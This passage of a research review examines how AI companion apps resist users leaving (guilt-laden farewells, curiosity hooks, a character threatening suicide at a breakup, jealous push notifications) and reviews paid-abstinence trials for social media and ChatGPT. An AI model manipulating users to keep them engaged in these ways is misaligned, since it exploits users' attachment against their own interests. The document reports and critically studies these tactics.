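After the chat, participants rated how curious, angry and guilty Jessie's reply had made them feel, and how much they expected to enjoy talking more. De Freitas and colleagues used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which checks whether a treatment changes a feeling and whether people with more of that feeling also behave differently. If both are true, the feeling may be part of how the treatment works.

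Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the curiosity hook. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and wrote more words after all five tactics, but not why they stayed longer, which fits people sending a quick retort and then leaving. Guilt and enjoyment did not help explain any of these effects.

The result for enjoyment is the most secure because a follow-up experiment with 1,160 people confirmed it with a simpler comparison. People who got the curiosity hook stayed longer than people who got a neutral goodbye, though they expected no more enjoyment from continuing. The hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. Jessie's "one more thing" was a scripted line and didn't refer to anything in particular.

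Curiosity may matter less than the paper suggests. In the follow-up, it accounted for an estimated six or seven extra seconds and about 0.3 of a message, while the hook added 82 seconds and 3.4 messages in the main experiment. Politeness could explain some of the rest, since people almost automatically ask what it is when someone says they have one more thing to say.

People had known Jessie only briefly, which may explain the absence of guilt. De Freitas and colleagues had doubted that a single short chat would produce much of it. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) argues that chatbots retain people by simulating investment in a relationship, which exploits their attachment and guilt. Both could be right if people feel guilty about leaving only after they have formed a relationship with the chatbot.

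The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, 50 for each tactic. In 75.4% of them, the person said again that they were leaving. Many were polite, including 43.5% of those whom Jessie had "grabbed" by the arm, one of whom offered to come back after eight. Others were less gentle ("I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol"). So a good part of the measured engagement was people saying goodbye again. Two of the tactics produced less than one extra message on average, and a second goodbye would take about that much.

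### Does the manipulation drive users away?

Companies would have a reason to drop manipulative farewells if these drove users away. Restraint, emotional neglect and pressure raised users' intention to quit, the first two by more than 24 points. But the curiosity hook and the suggestion of leaving too soon had no detectable effect on it. Those two tactics account for about half of the manipulative replies in the audit, and the curiosity hook also held people longest. Companies that feared losing customers would therefore have a reason to replace the cruder tactics with the curiosity hook.

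Participants recognized the manipulation to some extent, rating all five tactics as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but they didn't consider the tactics reason enough to quit. Noticing manipulation may still help in the moment. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), which announces a talk by De Freitas, says that people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to stay in the conversation out of curiosity.

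The people who chatted with Jessie had met the chatbot only fifteen minutes earlier, were being paid, and sent a prewritten goodbye because the software told them to. A manipulative farewell delayed their exit by an average of a minute or two at most. No one in these experiments was leaving a companion they had confided in for a year or trying to quit for good. The people who said they would quit had read a few lines about a fictional app and had nothing to give up.

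### Leaving a partner

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had begun a romance with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. (This is a different Chen from the one in the advertising experiment described earlier.) Thirteen of them also shared excerpts from their chats. Ten of the relationships were continuing and six had ended.

Several participants described companions that never let a conversation wind down. One woman's companion followed everything she said with another question. Others appealed for care. When a student told his AI partner that he was tired of studying, it said this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He asked what was worrying it, and the conversation shifted from his tiredness to its needs. Another participant had to swear every morning that she really loved her companion, which kept saying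 it didn't believe her.

In the worst case, a 21-year-old woman was dating a Character.AI character that another user had based on a mentally ill figure from a novel. The character became insulting and controlling, and it threatened suicide when she tried to break up with it. This frightened her even though she knew it was not a person. She still left, and says she is now scared to try another AI relationship.

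A second woman decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support. The farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything", but that relationship also ended. The participant who failed to stay away was a 20-year-old who wanted to give up Kindroid. He went back because the companions looked so lifelike when they waved or moved their mouths as they talked, and he doesn't describe any plea or threat.

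Chen and Hiniker propose the term relationship-based deceptive patterns for features that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that users serve the product's interests instead of their own. Such features predate chatbots. In "confirmshaming", for instance, a website words the button for declining an offer so that pressing it feels like letting someone down. An AI companion has far more opportunity to exploit this impulse, because the user has come for a relationship. One participant's AI boyfriend picked fights and then blocked her, and making up used so many messages that she hit the daily limit and had to pay for more.

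The study is good evidence that these things happen, but it doesn't reliably show how often. Its 16 participants came from Reddit, RedNote and Discord or had posted publicly about their relationships, and they chose which excerpts to share. Without a comparison group, it's impossible to tell whether the woman with second thoughts would have hesitated anyway. Chen and Hiniker say that companies design companions to hold on to users, but interviews with users can't establish what a company intended.

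*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) provides similar but inconclusive evidence from a larger set of chat logs. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average as it did after other messages. Romantic messages may prolong conversations, or people who are already absorbed may be more inclined to flirt. How attachment builds over weeks is a separate question from how a chatbot responds when a user tries to leave.

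### Deleting the app

Some obstacles to quitting a product have nothing to do with conversation. For *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) signed up to five popular companion apps in November 2025, paid for subscriptions, and then tried to cancel them. They found it unclear how to unsubscribe from four of the five (Linky, Replika, Paradot and HiWaifu). All five also sold a virtual currency, which tends to leave users with a small unspent balance that they lose if they quit.

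They told each character that they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character begged them not to go and said it would miss them deeply. Replika's asked what was making them want to cancel, and Linky's asked, "Why would you do that?" HiWaifu's mildly reproached them but walked away, and Paradot sent a picture of its character with a blank expression. They sent only one message per app, from new accounts, so these replies are weak evidence of how the characters would respond to a long-standing user.

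Leaving in silence doesn't avoid everything either. HiWaifu showed a pop-up suggesting similar characters every time the researchers closed a chat.

### Messages after the user has gone

An app can keep sending notifications after a user closes it. Linky sent Rauh and colleagues dozens a day, most of them sexually suggestive, and turning them off involved at least four settings on two screens. Linky and Paradot also gave users virtual currency for turning notifications on.

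Some of these messages respond to the user's absence. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), which examines open-source companion software, describes a program called Psycheros that can start a conversation on a schedule or when the user has been inactive. A cooldown check limits how soon it can try again. In Chen and Hiniker's interviews, a woman visiting her human boyfriend in another city got notifications in which her Character.AI companion asked why she was with someone else and told her "I could be better". Another participant suspected her companion's messages were partly the platform nudging her to chat, but also thought the companion might need the company.

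How well such messages work is less clear. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) reports that, in the logs of one companion system, users answered 96 of 428 unprompted messages (22.4%) within an hour. They answered 72.6% of ordinary replies in the same time, but the two rates aren't directly comparable, because a person who has just written something is usually still there. A comparison with hours when the system sent nothing would be more useful, because some of the people who answered would have come back anyway.

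A success rate of one in five is low for a single message, but it is less reassuring when an app sends many. If each message had an independent 22% chance of an answer, three a day would bring a user back on about half of all days. The real chances are not independent, because someone who has muted the app ignores every message. Muting or deleting the app is a fairly complete defense if the user can find the settings.

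### Do general-purpose assistants prolong conversations too?

De Freitas and colleagues left assistants such as ChatGPT out of their audit because companies don't market them as companions. Some users treat them as companions anyway. The student whose partner expressed worry about being abandoned was talking to ChatGPT, which also told him as he left for school that it wanted to hear about his day that evening. Another participant's partner was xAI's assistant, Grok. When he said its words had made him feel better, it asked him to tell it more.

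*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 general-purpose models against nine rules for social behavior. One rule forbids engagement hooks, defined as tactics that extend a conversation, encourage return visits or foster emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for. Grok-4.7 broke a rule in 13.8% of checks, GPT-6 Astra in 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 28.6%, while the DeepSeek and Qwen models stayed at around 60%. The lowest rate in April 2026 was 27.2%, so the leading models are improving quickly.

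These rates cover all nine rules, and engagement hooks were not among the three that models broke most often. Huang and colleagues also chose or rewrote their test messages to provoke violations, so the rates overstate how often a typical user would see one. But most of the tests stop after one reply. When the researchers ran 16 of the models through longer conversations, a larger share of conversations contained a violation.

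Some evidence counts against the idea that chatbots are designed to prolong conversations. In *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), GPT-4.1 asked fewer follow-up questions over four weeks, and there were signs that it also asked fewer of people who reported more depression, anxiety or loneliness. Character.AI showed no consistent strategy for engaging users in distress. A product designed to prolong conversations would presumably ask more questions and have a consistent strategy for keeping distressed users engaged.

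But the same work treats the decline in questions as a failing, on the grounds that a good question helps a distressed person think a problem through instead of dwelling on it. Chen and Hiniker count constant follow-up questions among the ways companions keep people from leaving. Both can be right about different questions, so counting questions is a poor test of whether an assistant is trying to keep its user. A better test would be to say goodbye to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 200 times each, as De Freitas and colleagues did with the companion apps.

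## What happened when people were paid to quit social media?

Nobody has followed large numbers of people after they quit a chatbot for good. Researchers know much more about quitting social media because they have been paying people to do it since at least 2016, with more than 35,000 participants in the largest trial. A social media feed, where software selects the posts each user sees, differs from a chatbot, but it is also free and engaging, and many of its users say they would rather not be on it. These trials are therefore the largest body of evidence on what people lose and what changes when they leave such a product.

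The trials cover only part of the chain of conditions set out earlier. Researchers paid people to leave, so nobody had to notice any influence or decide that it was harmful. The trials do measure whether people stay away once they have agreed to, and how their mood and opinions differ afterwards.

### Four weeks without Facebook in 2018

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Recruitment ads reached 1.9 million users, of whom 2,897 completed the first survey and entered the trial.

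People who quit spent less time online and more time on offline activities, such as watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They reported higher well-being and became less politically polarized, but they knew less about the news.

After the payments stopped, the people who had quit Facebook kept using it much less than those who had never left, and they also put a lower price on it. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual ways of valuing Facebook may overstate what it is worth to its users.

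Someone who expects to miss a product badly may never try going without it. But if a month's absence lowers the price people ask to stay away, they may have overestimated at first how much they would miss it. The price could also fall for other reasons, such as a weaker habit or a new substitute. In each case, what people demand before leaving is a poor guide to how they will feel a month later.

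### Staying away for $150

Two of the same economists, Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow, then led a much larger trial before the 2020 presidential election with researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta paid for the study, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports the political results, and a separate paper reports the emotional results.

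The team ran parallel experiments on 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all of whom spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of each sample $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election, while the rest got $25 for staying off for only the first week. Paying everyone to take a break made both groups see themselves as part of a study about quitting, so they were less likely to drop out at different rates or to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

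Meta deactivated the accounts, but participants could log back in at any time if they gave up the payment. Before the trial, about 90% of them used the platform on a given day. Once only the six-week group was still being paid, at $25 a week, 15% to 20% of that group used it on a given day.

People continued to use the platforms less after the payments ended, though most of their old use returned. Between the election and the end of December, those who had quit for six weeks spent 23% less time on Facebook and 15% less on Instagram than the comparison group. These figures roughly indicate how well people stay away without a reward, but they may underestimate it for someone who leaves a chatbot because they feel manipulated. That person has their own reason to stay away, while these participants quit mainly because they were promised $150.

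### Where the time went

In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) used software to track phone use among participants who agreed to it. Quitting Facebook reduced time on the Facebook app by 37 minutes a day, but total time on phone apps fell by only about nine minutes because participants spent roughly three-quarters of the freed time on other apps, including four minutes a day on Instagram. Quitting Instagram freed 20 minutes a day, all of which went to other apps.

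The 2018 trial had suggested a larger shift to offline activities, but it relied on people's own reports of how they spent their time. The phone data are better evidence, and they suggest that quitting one product is quite different from quitting the whole category. If chatbot users behave similarly, many who give up one assistant will soon switch to another.

### Small improvements in mood

After the election, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious during the previous four weeks. Quitting Facebook improved an index of the three by 0.060 standard deviations, and quitting Instagram by 0.041. An average person would move from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The effect was similar to about 4 people in 100 saying they were happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

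The team measured dozens of outcomes, enough that a few will look significant by chance. After correcting for this, the Facebook result remains statistically significant but the Instagram result does not. Quitting Instagram had a larger effect among women aged 18 to 24 (0.111 SD), which fits the common worry about that group. But the researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance, so it is better treated as a hypothesis to test.

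Neither heavier users nor people who started out unhappier benefited detectably more than others. In the first section's worked example, heavy users were assumed to suffer most of the harm. That may be true of other harms, but this trial does not support it for mood.

Quitting Facebook improved well-being by 0.06 SD. Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioral therapy improve it by 0.27 SD on average, according to a review of 419 trials that Allcott and colleagues cite. Quitting achieved 22% of that, which isn't bad for something that takes no effort beyond staying logged out. But the effect is far too small to suggest that Facebook was making most of its users miserable.

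Allcott and colleagues also searched for all earlier randomized trials in which people gave up social media for at least a week, and found seven. The effects ranged from 0.02 SD, in a trial of 151 people where the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero, to 0.47 SD in a trial of 140. The average, weighted toward the more precise trials, was 0.11 SD.

That is nearly twice the 2020 estimate for Facebook. Part of the gap could be real, since the trials took place in different years and some covered all social media. But the earlier results were typically uncertain by about 0.14 SD in either direction, so most of these trials were too small to detect an effect of 0.06 SD. Clear effects found in small trials tend to be overestimates, because only an unusually large result stands out from the noise, so the 2020 figure is more reliable.

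The same data show how much random assignment matters. When the team ignored it and estimated the effect of Facebook and Instagram the way most earlier research had, the results were wrong in unpredictable directions, and some had the wrong sign.

### Did quitting change what people believed?

The political results matter more here than the emotional ones, because a user who leaves a persuasive chatbot hopes to protect their opinions. The two trials' political results appear to conflict.

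In 2018, quitting Facebook reduced political polarization, as measured by an overall index. Issue polarization, which is how far apart supporters of the two parties are on policy, fell by 0.10 SD. Affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own side than towards the other, fell by 0.06 SD, a drop small enough that it could be due to chance.

In 2020, quitting had no detectable effect on issue polarization. The data rule out an effect larger than 0.04 SD in either direction, so one as large as the 2018 result would have shown up. Affective polarization fell by about 0.03 SD for each platform, which could be chance. Even if the drop was real, it would reverse only about a year and a half of the growth in affective polarization among Americans since 1978. Quitting also made no detectable difference to whether people thought the election was legitimate, although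 accusations of fraud were widespread on social media at the time.

Allcott and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. During a presidential election, people hear about politics from so many sources that removing one changes little. The two trials also asked about different issues. Trial size may matter too, because the 2018 trial was less than a tenth as large as the Facebook part of the later one, which made its estimates less precise. Together, the trials suggest that a few weeks without Facebook has little or no effect on people's political opinions.

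It would be easy to conclude that leaving offers no protection against persuasion. But quitting removed surprisingly little political material. Only about 6% of the content that people viewed on Facebook in 2020 was about politics. If time divides up in the same way as content, then over the five weeks in which only one group was away, quitting removed

$$37 \text{ minutes} \times 0.06 \times 35 \text{ days} \approx 78 \text{ minutes}$$

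of political posts. Those posts came from both parties and from friends, newspapers and cranks, so they would partly have cancelled one another out. Meanwhile participants said they were still getting political information from other sources about 25 times a week, only about one time fewer than the comparison group.

Opinions can also outlast the exposure that produced them, as they did in the chatbot experiments. Most participants had presumably been on Facebook for years. If Facebook had polarized them in 2016, five weeks away in 2020 might not reverse that, and the trial would then find no effect. Allcott and colleagues say only that any effect is either small or takes longer than five weeks to build up.

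### Rumours, news and political action

The trial found some signs that quitting protected people against specific false claims. People who quit Facebook were less likely to believe that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast, that Hunter Biden's laptop proved that his father had taken foreign bribes, or that Joe Biden was a pedophile. Their overall ability to tell true stories from misinformation improved by 0.042 standard deviations, but the improvement was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

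It makes sense that leaving social media would work better against rumours than against polarization. People can hear the case for lower taxes anywhere, but a lurid story about a candidate may circulate mainly on the platform. If a chatbot invents a claim for one user and nobody else is making it, quitting the chatbot would likewise cut off the claim's only source.

Quitting also reduced people's knowledge of recent news by 0.098 SD, about 18% of the gap between people with and without a college degree. Those who quit were less likely to know, for instance, that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the Supreme Court. This loss is better established than the gain on misinformation and more than twice as large. It also matches what happened in 2018. A platform can mislead and inform people at the same time, and those who leave can't keep the information while avoiding the misinformation.

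The clearest political effect was a drop in an index of participation, by 0.167 SD among people who quit Facebook and 0.090 SD among those who quit Instagram. The drop came mainly from people posting less about politics and signing fewer online petitions, and turnout did not change. Leaving mostly stopped people from doing things that the platform made easy. With a chatbot, the equivalent might be using a donation link or a checkout button in the conversation.

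Quitting Facebook may have reduced votes for Donald Trump, with an effect equivalent to 1.3% of his voters switching to Joe Biden. The estimate just missed the significance threshold that the team had set beforehand, and it is hard to reconcile with the finding that people's opinion of Trump hardly changed. A real effect of that size could decide a close election, but this estimate is only weak evidence of one.

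Time away also slightly lowered people's trust in political information from the platform they had left, but didn't affect their trust in other sources. Allcott and colleagues suggest that a break may have made users more aware of how much of what they had read was poor or false. If so, the steps in the chain can happen in reverse order, and some people notice the problem only after they leave. A trial week away from a chatbot could then help even someone who sees nothing wrong with the chatbot, though the change in trust was tiny and this explanation is a guess.

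### Wanting everyone to quit

In all these trials, people quit while their friends kept using social media. People lose more by quitting when their friends stay, and in some cases this can keep them on a product they wish did not exist.

For *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,000 American college students in 2023 to put a price on three versions of a four-week break from TikTok or Instagram. The students had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers could later make them a randomly chosen offer and would hold them to their answers. *Product market traps in social media*, a summary for policymakers (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), gives the average answers of students who used the platforms.

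| Four-week break | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| The student quits and everyone else carries on | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| The student quits, and other participating students at the university are also offered money to quit | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| All participating students at the university quit together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The same people who demanded money to quit on their own would, on average, have paid for everyone to quit. Students who did not use the platforms were even more willing, and 83% of those who did not use TikTok would have paid something to have it switched off on campus.

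To see how both answers can make sense, take a student whose valuations match the TikTok averages, and set her well-being at zero for a month in which nobody on campus has the app. She would pay $24 to get to that month, so the present situation, in which she and her friends all use TikTok, is worth −$24 to her. She would need another $55 to quit by herself, so being the only one without it is worth

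$$-24 - 55 = -79$$

dollars. She has no way of reaching zero on her own. Her choice is between −$24 and −$79, so she keeps scrolling. If a researcher offered her $40 to quit alone, she would refuse, and an economist who saw only the refusal would wrongly conclude that TikTok was making her better off. Nothing in this requires her to be addicted or confused, and that is what makes the trap different from the habits that a later section takes up.

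For the average Instagram user, the same calculation gives −$6 for staying and −$53 for leaving alone. The trap is weaker on Instagram, where 46% of users would have paid for a joint exit, compared with 60% of TikTok users.

Bursztyn and colleagues asked users who would prefer a world without Instagram or TikTok why they stayed. The most common main reason was fear of missing out, at 76% for Instagram and 40% for TikTok. They also applied the method to map apps, which don't leave people out when their friends use them, and did not find users trapped in the same way. Only 5% of respondents said they would prefer a world without map apps.

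The dollar figures are less reliable than they look. The joint break was to go ahead only if two-thirds of the students at a university signed up, and in the Instagram survey students put the chance of that at about 45%. This probably didn't inflate the result, because students who thought the break was likelier were willing to pay more. A bigger worry is that the answers depend on how the question is asked. When the researchers asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without the app, well below the 60% who would have paid for a month's joint break. For Instagram, the direct question gave the higher figure (57%). Students evidently see a month off with their classmates differently from abolishing the app, and the TikTok result in particular may partly reflect the appeal of a shared break.

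Some outside evidence supports the idea that quitting a platform by yourself undoes only part of its harm. Allcott and colleagues describe research on Facebook's arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005, when whole campuses got it at once. Students' mental health worsened by 0.085 SD, about 40% more than the improvement from quitting alone in 2020. Facebook was a very different product by 2020, so the comparison is weak evidence.

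Chatbots may not trap users in the same way, because talking to one is mostly private. A person who gives up Replika does not miss their friends' posts, so in this respect leaving a chatbot should be easier than leaving Instagram. But competition could create a similar trap. A student might wish that nobody on the course used AI for essays and still be unwilling to be the only one who writes without it. As with social media, the company would see a loyal customer and have no reason to change anything.

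Companies can also profit from making life worse for people who don't use their products. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of iPhones, which show messages from other iPhones in blue bubbles and those from Android phones in green. The color's only use to the iPhone's owner is to show who doesn't have an iPhone.

### People who turn the money down

All these numbers come from people who agreed to quit for the payment offered. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users to the 2020 trial. About 6% clicked, and about 8% of those agreed to take part and were willing to deactivate. In the end, the trial included about one in 530 people invited. The 2018 trial was slightly more selective.

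Most of those who are missing probably ignored a survey invitation. The students in the collective-trap experiment give a better idea of how many people object to quitting itself, because they had already started the survey when they were asked to join the deactivation study. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok version and 46% of those who began the Instagram version chose to take part in the deactivation study.

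It's hard to say how the refusers would have fared if they had left. Someone who wants $500 to leave Facebook for a month may run a business there and would be worse off without it. Someone else may ask for $500 because they feel unable to get through an evening without Facebook, and that person might gain more from leaving than anyone in the trial. The researchers weighted their sample to match Facebook's users on party, race, education and time spent on the platform, but weighting can't correct for reasons for refusing that the data don't capture.

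People who turned down $25 a week to stay away would presumably have done so less faithfully if they had taken part for that amount. The finding that at least four in five participants stayed away on a given day is therefore probably too high for users in general. Participants were also paid to stay away, which people leaving a chatbot won't be. All of them were adults, so the trials provide little evidence about teenagers, the group many people worry about most.

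### A feed and a conversational partner

The findings on beliefs probably carry over to chatbots less than the other results do. A feed mixes thousands of conflicting voices, whereas a chatbot designed to persuade argues one side and answers objections. In the trial by Velez and colleagues described earlier, one openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 SD, about ten times the largest change in polarization on policy issues consistent with the 2020 data. Someone who avoids that conversation therefore avoids far more influence than someone who gives up 78 minutes of miscellaneous political posts. The weak effects of quitting Facebook are no reason to think that avoiding a persuasive chatbot is pointless.

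The findings on substitution seem more likely to hold for AI systems, and may even understate the problem. One general-purpose assistant can do most of what another does, whereas Instagram is a poor substitute for someone's network of Facebook friends.

Quitting a companion app also involves a different loss from quitting social media. Participants in the 2020 trial kept Messenger and WhatsApp, so they lost the feed but could still talk to everyone they knew. Someone who quits a companion app keeps their human friends but loses the companion. No social media trial has asked people to give up anything comparable, so the modest price of $25 a week may be a poor guide to how much they would want to be paid to do it.

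## What happened when people were paid to quit AI assistants?

The closest counterpart to the social media trials ran between May and July 2026, when Zhao and colleagues paid American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants. They followed the design of the 2020 Facebook trial: 306 people gave up AI for 14 days at $40 a week, and 319 gave it up for one day. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, helped fund the payments through a research grant but had no part in the design or analysis.

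The trial is good evidence of how people feel during a break from AI, but much weaker evidence of how much the break harms their work. Less controlled sources are more useful for judging the harm to work, including work diaries, a national ban, outages and surveys that ask people to name a price.

### Less lonely, but not happier

Participants had been using ChatGPT as their main assistant for at least a month. About 84% said they used it most often for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations that Zhao and colleagues collected. Both groups answered the same questionnaires before and during the two weeks, along with short daily surveys about whom they had seen and how long they had worked.

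| Outcome during the two weeks | Two-week group compared with one-day group (SD) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of meeting people in person | +0.18 | Yes |
| Number of social interactions per day | +0.15 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No, narrowly |
| Time spent socializing | +0.13 | No |
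| Time spent working | −0.05 | No |

The drop in loneliness could plausibly be anything from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD. Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect effects of 0.3 SD, so an effect a third of that size is close to the limit of what they could measure. They had predicted the drop in advance, which counts in its favor. They changed their statistical model after registering the plan, but the original model produced a similar estimate.

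The trial of 625 people showed no significant change in emotional state or broader well-being. A trial of that size would probably not have detected an improvement as small as the 0.06 SD rise in mood in the Facebook trial, so the two results don't conflict.

The groups did not differ reliably in time spent socializing over the two weeks as a whole, but the gap between them widened from day to day. This may be because people need time to rearrange their evenings, and it suggests that a longer break might have had a larger effect.

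### Where the extra company came from

Zhao and colleagues suspect that assistants displace small exchanges between people. Without ChatGPT, someone might ask their mother for a recipe or brainstorm with a colleague. A few participants described doing this. But when the two-week group wrote about how their social lives had changed, only 7.7% of the answers mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have sought from AI. Slightly more (9.2%) mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions. About 42% described an improvement, an equal share described little or no change, and 9% described a worse or mixed experience.

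The recipe story is therefore plausible for a minority. A mediation analysis also gives it some support, since people who were socializing more after one week tended to be less lonely after two. But the researchers did not assign anyone to socialize, and people who start to feel less lonely may go out more.

All these outcomes are self-reported, and everyone knew which group they were in. A person ten days into an AI fast may be looking for signs that it is helping. Having the comparison group fast for a day reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

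Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but their daily minutes of use made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI gradually becomes part of people's routines, so removing it changes more for long-term users. Early adopters may also differ from later ones in ways unrelated to routine.

### How many people stayed away?

Of the 306 people in the two-week group, 263 completed the final survey, and 214 of those had fully complied. So the share known to have stayed away for the whole period is

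$$\frac{214}{306} \approx 0.70$$

Another 49 people (16%) sent AI at least one message when they shouldn't have, and the remaining 43 (14%) dropped out. Compliance was therefore between 70%, if none of the dropouts stayed off AI, and 84%, if all of them did.

The one-day group did no better by this measure, even though a day without ChatGPT should be easier than two weeks. Only 217 of its 319 members (68%) both finished the survey and complied. More of the one-day group dropped out (26%, compared with 14% of the two-week group). They stood to earn a bonus of $5.71 rather than $80, which probably gave them less reason to keep answering questionnaires. The 70% figure for the two-week group therefore partly measures willingness to complete surveys. Among people who finished, 92% of the one-day group and 81% of the two-week group complied.

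Zhao and colleagues reweighted the loneliness data to account for the uneven dropout and got similar estimates, but reweighting can only adjust for differences they measured.

The blocking had gaps too. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services in Chrome and checked participants' ChatGPT history, which also shows messages sent from a phone. It could not detect someone using Gemini on a phone or Claude in another browser. Those violations were discovered only if participants admitted them, and the $80 bonus was for people who complied. AI summaries in search results are also hard to block by web address without blocking the search engine.

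True abstinence was therefore probably somewhat lower than measured, which would make the estimated benefit of abstaining too small. If people who broke the rule got no benefit, a difference of 0.10 SD across the group would mean about 0.12 SD for the 81% who kept to it.

### After the block came off

Two weeks after the trial, people from the two-week group reported spending much less time on AI than the comparison group, by 0.43 SD. Their ChatGPT logs don't clearly confirm this. Among the 326 people who shared their data, those from the two-week group spent about 68 fewer minutes on ChatGPT over the fortnight than before the trial, or just under five minutes a day. Neither this change nor the change in the number of messages they sent was reliably different from the comparison group's.

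People who have just been praised and paid for abstaining may want to believe they have cut down. The logs may also have missed a real reduction, because they cover only ChatGPT and the estimates from them are very imprecise. The trial provides no solid evidence that a paid break leads people to use AI less afterwards. By contrast, Facebook users measurably reduced their use of Facebook after a six-week break.

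Loneliness was still lower in the two-week group, by 0.16 SD. If these people were using ChatGPT about as much as before, the benefit can't have depended on staying away from it. They may have kept up the contacts they had renewed. The estimate is less reliable than the one from the trial itself because a third of the comparison group had stopped responding by then. Its range of uncertainty (roughly 0.03 to 0.30 SD) easily includes the earlier figure. The two-week group also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, differences that had not appeared when the break ended.

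### A break without a reason to leave

The participants in this trial were not trying to get away from ChatGPT. As far as anyone knows, it was not manipulating them, and the researchers did not measure whether their opinions or purchases changed. As in the social media trials, participants didn't have to notice a problem or decide to leave, and they all knew they could go back in two weeks.

The 70% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many people would quit a manipulative assistant, especially without a block or a bonus. The participants were also practical users, so their experience is weak evidence about people who use chatbots for company.

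### Getting the work done without AI

The two groups worked for about the same time, but people can work the same hours and get less done. The Jerusalem Post's *Taking a two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness in users, study shows* reports that the trial did not establish whether the quality or quantity of their work changed.

A much smaller study suggests what those hours may have looked like. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), ten South Koreans went four working days without language models. Six were students, and the others included a junior developer and a private English teacher. Each participant received about $48, wrote a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use a model, and gave an interview at the end. Abstaining was voluntary, but anyone who was struggling could install a blocker. The researchers excluded an eleventh participant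 who did not follow the rules.

Participants mostly described delaying work and lowering their standards. One graduate student put tasks off until the study was over and decided that emails to her professor no longer needed perfect English. Another student gave up on organizing information that she would normally have given to a model. The English teacher found that looking for materials took much longer than she expected, so she rearranged her schedule or worked overtime. Of these changes, only the overtime would necessarily appear in a measure of working hours.

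Going without an assistant had benefits. Participants understood their work better when they had put the reasoning together themselves, and felt the results were more their own. Some also asked other people for help, as in the larger trial, and two found this more useful than asking a model. But they were reluctant to ask, and one participant avoided it for fear of looking like a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who bothers others with questions they could easily look up.

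Oh and colleagues deliberately recruited people who depended heavily on AI for practical tasks, so the study can't show how common these difficulties are. The diaries also can't show how often people felt tempted, because the researchers asked for at least five entries a day, and the total of 200 is exactly five a day from each of the ten people. The study is more useful as a catalogue of what can go wrong. Participants would presumably have had more trouble if their work had been more urgent. One student said she would not have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment that week.

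### Developers who would not work without AI

Reluctance like that student's has become a serious obstacle to research on professional programmers. In August 2025, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, began paying experienced open-source developers $50 an hour to work on their own projects. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR allowed AI on a random half of the tasks. In the first version of this experiment, earlier in 2025, tasks had taken 19% longer with AI.

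Recruitment for the second version was harder because a growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI, even at that rate. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the study to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that prohibited AI. The lower pay probably contributed, since the first version had offered $150 an hour, but METR attributes most of the reluctance to how much developers now expect AI to help.

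Tasks now took 18% less time with AI for developers who had also taken part the first time, but only 4% less for new recruits. Both estimates are too imprecise to rule out no saving, and METR thinks they are probably too low because the people and tasks missing from the study are those AI helps most.

A developer who won't give up AI for some tasks when paid $50 an hour is unlikely to give it up for all tasks for $40 a week.

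### When access disappears

Bans and outages avoid this problem because they cut off people who would never have volunteered. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in April 2023 over privacy concerns, and the service returned about four weeks later. Two teams compared programmers in Italy with programmers in nearby countries, using records from GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code.

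*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for four months. During Italy's ban on ChatGPT, Italian developers produced 6.4% less by a measure that counts new projects and code contributions, and a measure of how readily they took up new programming languages fell by 8.4%. When ChatGPT returned, they commented on and reviewed one another's work 9.6% more.

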